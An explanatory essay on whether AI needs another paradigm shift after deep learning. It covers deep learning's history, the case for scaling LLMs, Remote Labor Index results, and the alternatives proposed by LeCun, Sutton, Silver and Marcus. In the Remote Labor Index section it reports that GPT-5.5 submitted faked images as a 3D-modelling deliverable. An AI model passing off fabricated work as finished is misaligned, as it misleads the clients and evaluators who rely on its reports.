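# Whether AI could see another paradigm shift as large as deep learning, and whether it would speed the field up

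## What a paradigm shift in AI is, and what happened after 2006

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It trains neural networks with many layers, which learn their own features from data instead of using features and rules that people design by hand. In 2006 most machine-learning researchers thought the method was impractical, but within about ten years it dominated the field. People now disagree about whether another change that large will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. They also disagree about whether such a change would speed up progress or only keep it going.

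### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten scores, one per digit. To train it, researchers show it examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to work out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Most of a model's "parameters" are weights. A network is deep if it has several layers between input and output.

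A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network then predicts text it has not seen.

According to *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), all the labs at the start of 2025 used pretraining, then finetuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward rather than imitation. The model tries something, receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. During 2025, by Karpathy's account, labs added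 another major stage, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. This stage produces "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it is the main thing AI chips supply. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability, so a threefold gain means it needs a third as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, multiplies the two to get "effective compute". A lab that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency therefore has six times the effective compute. The name "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since much of the measured efficiency gain may come from better training data.

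Some improvements help about equally at every model size, while others, called scale-dependent innovations, help more as training compute grows. The transformer seems to be scale-dependent. In one set of small experiments, its advantage over an older design rose from about sixfold to 26-fold as compute increased thirtyfold.

### Kuhn's word, and what AI researchers do with it

The term "paradigm shift" goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) defines paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community of researchers its model problems and solutions. In Kuhn's account, scientists mostly do "normal science", in which they solve puzzles with shared tools and assumptions and ignore or explain away results that do not fit. If enough of these results pile up, scientists lose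 confidence in the paradigm and a crisis begins. A revolution follows if a rival set of tools and assumptions replaces the old one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought scientific revolutions differed in kind from normal science and were not just faster periods of it, and a new paradigm may not explain everything the old one did. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn wrote that a revolution could involve fewer than 25 people and look unimportant from outside. He also reported there that a sympathetic reader had found him using "paradigm" in at least 22 ways.

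AI researchers use the term even more loosely. Karpathy writes "paradigm changes", in quotation marks, for things he found notable in a single year. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, describes prompting (giving a pretrained model its task in words) as a source of paradigm shifts. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dhar counts machine learning itself as a new paradigm, which displaced hand-written expert systems in the late 1980s and 1990s. This corrects the simpler account in which deep learning replaced rules, since many systems already learned from data by 2006. But people still had to prepare that data in a vocabulary the machine could use, which Dhar calls a major bottleneck. Deep learning went on to automate this preparation.

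In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) find that "model-types" such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines play much of the role that paradigms play in Kuhn's account. Researchers commit to one, pick problems that might extend its reach, and tend to blame a shortage of data or compute when it fails. But a model-type is not a theory, so it has no hypotheses about the world for an experiment to refute, and people adopt it because it works.

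In the engineering sense that is useful for AI, a paradigm shift is a change in the basic method developers use to build most leading AI systems, as opposed to an improvement within a method.

### How deep learning took over

Neural networks date from the 1950s, but for most of their history deep ones gave disappointing results. Bengio and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that deep networks were commonly believed to be too difficult to train. They often did worse than networks with only one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), though few people had published this because it was a negative result. Bengio and colleagues attributed the problem to training that starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, which in a deep network can lead to a poor solution.

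Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around this by training one layer at a time. They first trained the bottom layer to model the raw images, without using the labels. Then they froze its weights, ran every image through it, and trained the next layer to model the outputs. They repeated this for each layer above. Finally, a slower procedure adjusted all the weights together, starting from the sensible values that the layer-by-layer training had produced.

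They tested it on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits. A network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights got 1.25 per cent of them wrong. The best ordinary neural networks not tailored to the task got 1.5 per cent wrong, and a support vector machine, the leading rival method, got 1.4 per cent wrong. The deep network made only 15 fewer mistakes than the support vector machine, but the result mattered because it showed that researchers could train a deep network of this kind at all.

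These networks were still tiny. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed recent examples with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters and said they wanted 100 million, which meant weeks of training on an ordinary processor. They turned to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once; the card they used had 240 cores. Moving data on and off the card could take far longer than the arithmetic. When multiplying two large matrices, in one of their examples, the arithmetic took half a per cent of the total time. So they kept all the parameters on the card permanently and sent over the training examples in large batches. Without changing the learning algorithm, they trained large models up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor, and cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million parameters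 from several weeks to about a day.

ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images, had a yearly contest in classifying them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep network they had trained on two graphics cards. The contest had 1,000 categories, and an entry was marked wrong on an image if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features.

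*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) takes 2013 as the first year of the shift, which the mainstream of the field had largely not expected. That year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning alone, and within a few years it ranked among the three most influential in machine learning. The paper compares the distinctive keywords in its abstracts with those at the two older conferences and finds that they grew more similar over the following decade.

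They also followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the older conferences before 2013. Those who were already successful adapted more slowly. After 2013, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but rank lower in citations. Scoring ten points higher on a 100-point scale of persistence was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower. The difference is small, and the finding is only a correlation. The data also come only from machine-learning conferences, so they don't cover the change in neighbouring fields such as speech recognition and translation.

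The shift to deep learning then reinforced itself, as companies wrote free software for building neural networks and designed chips for running them. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet also changed how researchers judged methods, by moving tests to settings with a lot of data and compute, where deep learning does best. Any rival method now has to compete under those conditions. Dotan and Milli also reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the compute behind landmark results doubles about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterward.

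Researchers soon abandoned the 2006 idea of training networks layer by layer. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) note that very deep networks can train successfully without it, and that researchers who trained for long enough saw little or no benefit from adding it. They instead credit graphics chips, large sets of labelled examples, better starting weights, a simpler kind of unit, and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. A survey of published results in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) still found some advantage in the old technique. But the researcher Sander Dieleman, in a comment that the blog FastML reprinted, called it largely obsolete and remarked that deep networks had come to look much more like those of the 1980s. By 2016 the standard textbook, in a passage that the tutorial site Machine Learning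 Mastery quotes, described the technique, known as unsupervised pretraining, as "largely abandoned" outside language processing.

That exception causes some confusion, because LLM developers use the word "pretraining" every day. Language researchers kept the broader idea of learning from a large amount of unlabelled text first and specialising later, but developers now train all the layers of an LLM together instead of using the layer-by-layer procedure of 2006.

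Someone looking for the next big thing in 2006 could therefore have picked the right people but the wrong idea. Mostly, an old algorithm lasted, helped by faster chips, more data and a few tricks. The shift also has no single date. One can defensibly date it to 2006 for the idea, 2009 for the hardware, 2012 for the result or 2013 for the adoption, and the choice affects any projection of the next shift from the spacing of past ones.

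### Four sizes of change

The changes that people call paradigm shifts differ enormously in how much they replace.

| Size of change | What changes | Example | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field-wide method | The way most leading systems get their abilities | Deep learning, after 2012 | The general idea of learning from data |
| New architecture | The design of the network | The transformer, 2017 | Deep networks and backpropagation |
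| New training stage | What developers do after pretraining | Reasoning models trained by RL, 2024–25 | The transformer and pretraining |
| Routine improvement | One component, or the data | Better filtering of training text | Nearly everything |

By the definition above, deep learning clearly counts as a paradigm shift, a new training stage does not, and the transformer is a borderline case. A transformer is still a deep network, but it led to LLMs, and someone who had spent a career on earlier language systems could fairly say that the basic method had changed.

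A change can bring large improvements without replacing much of the existing approach. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to the new RL stage, with models staying about the same size while RL runs got much longer. Epoch AI's measure of software progress covers only the size of the improvement. It includes the move to transformers, the arrival of reasoning models and a cleaner data set alike, so it is useful for plotting a trend but not for deciding whether a paradigm has ended.

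*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, helps compare the sizes of paradigm shifts by arranging AI's landmarks as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Any two of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor. The question for anyone who expects a new paradigm is how far back AGI's branch would split from the trunk.

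LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both say that LLMs will not become AGI, but they disagree about what will. In Astral Codex Ten's reading, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well be another kind of deep-learning system, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. LeCun's approach would depart from current methods at about the transformer, and Marcus's at a more basic level, near deep learning itself. Someone who expects only another training stage might also call that a new paradigm, yet agree with the LLM companies about nearly everything.

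Old forecasts have the same problem. Robitzki's *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, a news item from shortly before 2020, reported on an analysis of 16,625 AI papers by *MIT Technology Review*. It suggested that researchers might soon move on from deep learning, since the field had changed its focus roughly every ten years since the 1950s. This forecast has been wrong so far about the field-wide method. It would look rather good if it had been about architectures, because the transformer then spread through most of the field.

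### Three questions that get run together

People who agree on how large a paradigm shift must be can still be arguing about different questions. One is whether a shift will come before AGI. That depends on whether present methods can reach AGI on their own and on how much time is left, since a new method is less likely to appear first if AGI is close. "LLMs can never be AGI" is a claim that AGI needs a new method. People often use it as if it also settled when AGI will arrive, but that depends on how long the new method would take to appear.

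A paradigm shift would not necessarily speed up progress. Kuhn's revolutions did not have to, and there is a specific reason to doubt that one in AI would. Astral Codex Ten argues that past AI paradigms let developers keep turning more compute into better results after an older method had stopped doing so efficiently. If that is right, the next paradigm would keep progress going at the same rate once LLMs stop improving efficiently. The opposing view is that a better method could bring a sudden jump. The historical measurements don't fit either view neatly.

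The third question is whether a new method would need fewer chips. By definition, a gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. But developers responded to deep learning, which made good use of compute, by buying much more of it. Knowing that a new method is fast or slow would not tell us how many chips it needs. People who work on compute governance (governing AI by tracking, limiting or setting rules on AI chips and training compute) worry most about a method that is fast and needs few chips, because a developer could then reach dangerous abilities with too few chips for anyone to notice.

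## The view that present methods are enough

Many people who work on AI expect no further paradigm shift before AGI. They think developers can build it from today's LLMs with more compute, more RL and a lot of engineering. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who disagrees with them, guessed in 2025 that they make up more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance. He wrote that many of them will agree, if asked directly, that the algorithms might change in important ways, but that they answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming.

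### Christiano's case for planning around existing techniques

The view goes back to an argument about planning that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in November 2016, before the transformer existed. He described "prosaic" AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning.

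Christiano put the chance that AGI would be prosaic at more than 10 per cent, though he did not predict it. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He also guessed that someone who had to write down a concrete way to build AGI in 1990 could have given the same cluster of ideas a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

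The rest of his argument was about where safety researchers should spend their time. They could start on prosaic AGI at once, because they already knew roughly what training it would involve. Their work would probably carry over to other kinds of AGI, which would share many of its techniques. And if AGI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and early safety work would matter most in that case.

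He also responded to the worry that unknown details would waste the effort. Suppose developers might use any of several designs, and the most likely one has a probability of one third. Researchers who assume that design will be right a third of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most three times as productive. In general, the gain is at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

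This reasoning works about as well if the chance that present methods are enough is 10 per cent as if it is 90, so it gives little reason to believe that they will be enough. People who believe they will be rely mostly on what has happened since.

### More compute and more RL

In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. In 2023 GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. The biggest difference was the amount of compute OpenAI used for pretraining, which grew roughly 100-fold with each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

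In 2024, when many observers thought progress had stalled, RL on problems with checkable answers gave developers another way to turn compute into ability. One test of that ability is GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that most people without a PhD in the field get wrong, even with half an hour and Google, but that people with one can mostly answer. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on it. OpenAI then used RL to turn a later model, GPT-4o, into the reasoning model o1, which scored 70 per cent, about the same as the PhDs. OpenAI also found that o1 kept getting more accurate on coding problems as its thinking time increased by up to 100 times.

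Developers are still adding compute, and it still seems to help. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview updated in November 2026, reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Pretraining is still producing gains too, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using OpenAI's published measurements of its base models.

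Further improvement through RL may take a great deal of compute, though. By one estimate, the gain from more RL compute grows only with its square root when measured against thinking: 10 times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as three times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much RL compute about as much as 100 times as much thinking. If that holds, labs need either fast-growing budgets or steady gains in efficiency to keep up the pace, and so far they have had both.

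LLMs might also reach AGI first for a commercial reason. Astral Codex Ten argues that the leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling LLMs still produces results. A better method could therefore exist in an academic paper and still not reach AGI first, because nobody tests it with enough compute to show that it is better.

### Predictions that LLMs overtook

LLMs have often done things soon after people said they never would. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed no text in the world explains this. Within about a year, GPT-4 could say what happens to the object. Critics also complained that GPT-2 could not reason or show common sense, and later models overcame many of those limits within a couple of years.

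The same thing happened with tests. After models had mastered most mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI built FrontierMath, whose easiest problems are about as hard as those in the mathematical Olympiads. Models solved hardly any of the benchmark's problems until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved about a quarter.

This record is a good reason to distrust critics' arguments that a text predictor cannot do a particular task even in principle. Their explanations sounded reasonable and turned out to be wrong. But a fair count would include the critics' claims that still stand, which people have less reason to repeat. Byrnes, for example, expects that no LLM will ever write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. A model that correctly answers a question about a table has also shown less ability than a robot that can clear a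 table.

### Learning on the job as an engineering problem

Today's LLMs still have an obvious weakness compared with a human employee, who keeps getting better at a job for months. Developers normally stop updating an LLM's weights before they release it. Anything it learns during a task stays in its context window, the text it can use at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless other software saves it.

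People who think present methods are enough see this as a problem engineers can work around. Engineers can make the context window longer, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, already takes in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text). They can also let the model keep notes and search them later, and retrain it on records of its work. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an LLM could learn to use a memory well the same way it learns to use any other tool. Another saw no important difference between an AI that learns a skill through a general learning algorithm and one that practises in training environments built by other AIs, since either way the AI can do the job.

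Byrnes thinks the difference matters. If an LLM had to run a restaurant, he would expect its developers to finetune it on a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for RL. No human owner has ever had to do anything like that. Such preparation might be slow or expensive, or impossible if the data don't exist, so the disagreement is partly about time and money. Engineers might close each gap separately and still produce something much less flexible than a person, who can just start work and figure it out.

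Models can already do some of this learning within a session. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. Retaining that learning for months is a separate problem.

Ordinary gains in reliability can also look like a new ability, though they need no new method. If an AI agent makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of its steps, it finishes a 100-step project about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If developers cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, it finishes the same project about 90 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step project about as often as it used to finish a 100-step one. But an agent with a fixed error rate will still nearly always fail if the project is long enough. People don't seem to work this way. They notice their mistakes and learn from them, so their success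 rate on a hard step often goes up the longer they spend on it.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most AI tests use fairly short tasks, often in software or writing. The Remote Labor Index instead uses whole freelance projects, so it comes closer to measuring whether AI can do a person's job. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* by starting with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They excluded work that was physical, that took a long time to show results, or that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, leaving 43 categories. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game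 development, product design and data analysis.

Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so they don't leak into training data.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, judging whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists in early tests, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

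In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures across all the agents were basic. About 18 per cent of deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36 per cent were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Center for AI Safety results quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The previous record was 4.17 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 per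 cent. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and all these agents run on LLMs.

Better models were only part of the reason. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that in the July tests each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent played a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models up to $50, because Fable 5 cost more to run. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, since US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all of the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6 per cent. Whether the gains came from the model or from the software around it hardly matters for the view that present methods are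 enough, since both are engineering, but it does matter to anyone using the scores to measure how fast the models themselves are improving.

Judging will also get harder. In 2025 the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. They spent about 11 minutes on each judgement, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex. AI judges can't yet replace human evaluators. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, they overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

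The index leaves out projects that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that involve teamwork, such as project management, so Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI could score 100 per cent and still do worse than people at other remote work. Every project also comes with all the information needed to complete it. This makes the test fair and repeatable, but it excludes what an employee learns over months in a job, so even a perfect score would not settle the argument about learning on the job.

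A different test from the same month had less favourable results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### How much continued progress proves

The scores show that present methods still work, but not that they will keep working. If LLMs have a ceiling above today's level, the graphs so far would look the same as if they had none.

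Progress so far is some evidence that present methods are enough, because it rules out low ceilings on what LLMs can do. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that LLMs will reach AGI, and divides the other 50 per cent equally among five possible ceilings on the way. Once LLMs have passed two of the ceilings, the other three account for 30 points, so the chance of reaching AGI rises to 50 out of 80, or about 63 per cent. After four ceilings it is 83 per cent. How far the evidence should move people depends on where they thought the ceilings were. Someone who always expected LLMs to get very good at self-contained projects and then fail at open-ended ones has no reason yet to change their mind. Some critics place the ceiling high, at the limit of the human knowledge that LLMs learn to imitate.

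Smooth growth doesn't show that a method will reach its goal. The discussion of *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* includes the example of Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. Cyc grew to 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number of statements doubled about every six years, a rate that would bring it to 100 million in 2032. Its builders hoped that Cyc would know as much as a typical person at that point, but few people now expect it to lead to AGI. However, Cyc's growth curve measured how much people had put in, while the Remote Labor Index measures finished work that a client would accept. The LLM trend is therefore much better evidence, though it still doesn't prove that present methods are enough.

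### A probability of 65 per cent

Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in a comment on Byrnes's post that if AGI arrives before 2035, it is "maybe like 65% likely" that LLMs "basically scaled to AGI". By AGI he meant the full automation of AI research and development. He added that he had not considered the estimate very carefully, and that he could hardly imagine going above 90 per cent or below 30.

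Greenblatt's figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2035. Someone who accepts it and thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before then should give 32.5 per cent to AGI from LLMs by that date and 17.5 per cent to AGI from something else. The figure does not apply to the other 50 per cent, which covers AGI arriving later or never. The condition also favours LLMs, since AGI is more likely to come early if the existing method works.

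Greenblatt was much less confident about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He gave around a 30 per cent chance that developers would build it basically by scaling LLMs, and said he felt even more confused about that question. Someone can therefore expect LLMs to automate AI research and still expect a different method to matter afterwards. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) discusses what more scaling would bring once AIs match the best humans.

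### What counts as the same method

Greenblatt's 65 per cent covers the LLMs of 2025 with extra compute, and he explicitly included systems that start from an LLM and then learn through RL on long tasks. Another commenter on Byrnes's post used the label "LLM++" for anything that is largely an LLM with a few added parts or some changes to its architecture. Christiano's prosaic AGI is broader still. It would probably include the transformer, which came a year after his essay, because the transformer is a better network design and not a new idea about how intelligence works.

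*Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that even insiders who are confident about AGI believe they need several new discoveries, and expect them to come, judging by the past rate of discovery. It is not clear how big these discoveries would have to be, so people could describe the same expectation as either "LLMs will scale to AGI" or "AGI needs new ideas".

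This makes the view hard to refute. If labs attach a memory that works, supporters of the view can call the result an improved LLM. If labs replace the transformer, supporters can say the new system is still a deep network. Something similar happened in 2024, when reasoning models were evidence against the idea that pretraining alone would be enough, but hardly anyone took them as evidence against LLMs. Critics can likewise call any useful addition the new paradigm they were waiting for.

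People on both sides could avoid this by saying in advance which changes would count as a new paradigm. If only a change in the basic method counts, a system that learned continually from its own experience, with no pretraining on human text, would qualify, but a pretrained transformer with a better memory would not.

They could also agree on a date. One commenter who replied to Greenblatt preferred 2030 or 2032 to 2035. He argued that by then developers will be running out of easily available text for pretraining, and growth in compute will have to slow because the chip industry will need to build new factories to sustain it. If LLMs have not fully automated AI research by 2032, he would treat that as strong evidence that a new paradigm is necessary.

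## The view that a different method is needed

Several of the people who created modern deep learning think LLMs will never become AGI, however much compute developers add. They include LeCun; Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in RL; and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later on OpenAI's GPT models. Marcus agrees that LLMs will fall short, but each of the five proposes a somewhat different replacement.

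| Researcher | What he thinks LLMs lack | What he proposes | Does it start from human text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world | Predicting the world in an abstract representation | No |
| Sutton | Learning from their own experience | RL that never stops | No |
| Silver | A way past human knowledge | RL from scratch, in worlds built for it | No |
| Marcus | Reliable abstract reasoning | Neural networks joined to symbolic programs | It can |
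| Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | Unpublished | Unknown |

### LeCun's world models

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts what will happen next, or what would happen if the system took a particular action. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

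An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a car drives down a street lined with trees, a model that generates the next frame has to predict where every leaf will be, even though the leaves don't affect the car. In lecture slides from April 2026, hosted by French Tech Journal (2026), LeCun argues that token-based generative models don't work with data like this.

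His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One neural network, the encoder, turns what the system has seen into a list of numbers that describes it, and does the same for what came next. Another network, the predictor, tries to guess the later description from the earlier one. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where *x* is what the system saw, *a* is the action it took, *y* is what came next, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. Since the error compares descriptions instead of pixels, the encoder can ignore the leaves. To plan, the system can try out different actions in its own predictions and choose the ones that should bring it closest to its goal.

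The encoder could also give everything the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeCun's slides list two kinds of remedy: rewarding the encoder for descriptions that carry a lot of information, and distillation, which trains the encoder to match another encoder, often a slowly changing copy of itself.

The results so far are promising but small. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel, a JEPA, matched or sometimes beat models with pretrained encoders on some simple control tasks, but did worse than them in visually complex 3D scenes. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, so it had learned some basic physics without being taught it explicitly. In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good training data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its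 size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*). That is evidence against relying on size alone, but a system also has to use its representation to complete tasks.

LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Sutskever has a good objection. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by Patel, he suggests that evolution may have given people a huge head start in vision and movement, and says that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. Most of the teenager's preparation therefore came before those few hours of practice.

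### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Sutton and Silver want AI to learn by RL from the consequences of its own actions, without needing a person's example to copy.

Sutton's well-known 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that use growing compute end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Many people took it as an argument for scaling LLMs. But LLMs also depend on an enormous store of human knowledge, and Sutton wants agents to learn without one. He has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

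When a network keeps learning, training on new material overwrites the weights that stored the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights. He and his colleagues designed the algorithm for a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Preserving that ability doesn't by itself protect what a network has already learned, so he still has to show that these ideas prevent forgetting in large systems.

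Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, as *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January 2026. The company had raised $1.1 billion by April (Aesop Academy, 2026). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation.

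Silver's earlier work gives this idea some support. In 2017 AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself until it beat the strongest existing programs. But AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, needed to imitate people first. DeepMind initially trained it on 971,000 games between people because RL from scratch made no progress.

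Real work is harder still, because an agent that starts from nothing may never find a reward. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. A pretrained model that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and can start learning from its successes. Silver's agents would learn in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach" them, which could make early rewards easier to find. But if Sutton's big world hypothesis is right, such a world would leave out much of the real world.

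### Marcus on adding symbols

Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable at applying abstract rules. A child who understands long multiplication can use it on numbers of any length, while a network that learned it from examples tends to fail on numbers much longer than those in the examples. A symbolic program avoids this problem because it stores the rule with variables, which are placeholders that any number can fill. But a person normally has to write the program's rules, and such programs are very bad at tasks like recognising a cat.

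Marcus therefore wants "neurosymbolic" systems that combine the two. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, shows how this can work. To solve a geometry problem, a symbolic program deduces everything it can from the diagram. If it gets stuck, a neural language model suggests adding a point or a line, and the program tries again. The program makes sure that every step of the proof is valid.

LLMs have since moved some way in this direction. In 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they could write and run ordinary code, which most AI agents can now do. Someone who thinks present methods are enough can accept this and call the code a tool, so Marcus's proposal is the hardest of the five to distinguish from what LLM companies already do. His proposal would be a new paradigm only if symbolic reasoning became a basic part of how the system gets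 its abilities.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever was puzzled in late 2025 that models could do well on hard tests and then make silly mistakes. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces another, then brings back the original bug when the user complains. He suspects that developers, perhaps without meaning to, choose reinforcement learning problems that resemble the tests.

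Sutskever compares this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

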